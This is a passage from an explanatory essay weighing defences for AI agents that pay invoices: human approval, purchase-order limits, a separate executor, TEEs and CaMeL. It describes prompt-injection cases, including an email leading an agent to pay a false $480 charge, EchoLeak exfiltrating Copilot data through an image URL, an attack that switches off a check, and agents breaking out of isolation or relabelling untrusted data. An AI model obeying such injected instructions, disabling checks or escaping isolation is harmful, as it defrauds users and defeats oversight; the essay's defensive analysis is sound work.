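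Some of the reduction in approvals comes from letting the user vouch for data. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. But the user then also vouches for any instruction in the email that they failed to notice. Approving each exact call is safer for payments.

The experiments counted approval requests and assumed that a person would approve those made during a successful task. They didn't test whether people notice a bad request. A clerk who sees only the vendor's email and a button has the same evidence as the agent and will probably approve the false $480 charge too. The clerk needs independent evidence, such as confirmation from the colleague who supposedly ordered the work. Requiring approval adds the clerk, the screen and the evidence on it to the TCB for any payment the clerk can allow.

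### Whether the executor is the smaller risk

The sceptic's case is strongest for a small company with an honest host. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company's account holds $200,000 and an attacker who breaks the executor takes all of it. If the chance of that is 1% a year, the expected loss is $2,000 a year. If ten false invoices for $480 each get through that year, the company loses $4,800. A broken executor would be the larger risk only if its chance exceeded 2.4% a year. A company in this position should fix its purchase orders before it pays for a TEE or a proof.

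Published attacks on office and coding assistants also partly support the sceptic. Neither the Copilot attack nor EchoLeak needed a flaw in a processor or a kernel. In EchoLeak, an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot send a user's data out through an image URL. But the incidents of 2026 included agents that broke out of their isolation, so that risk is real too.

Defenders of TCB work can reply that the $4,800 is small only because the executor enforces the limit. Without that limit, a single false invoice could be for $200,000. The purchase-order rule also depends on the executor, because an attacker who can alter the program can delete the rule. If CaMeL's interpreter runs on the agent's own server, an agent that takes over the kernel can relabel an untrusted amount as trusted. The Copilot attack also supports this reply, because it began by switching off the check.

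The reply is right that every such policy needs an executor the agent can't alter, but not every company needs the most expensive one. An ordinary second machine already keeps the agent from changing the rules, and a TEE adds protection mainly against whoever operates that machine.

The labels, the order database and the clerk can stay out of the TCB for the $500 limit if they can only refuse payments, as with a language model that screens for suspicious ones. The company can then add or change these checks without proving the core correct again.
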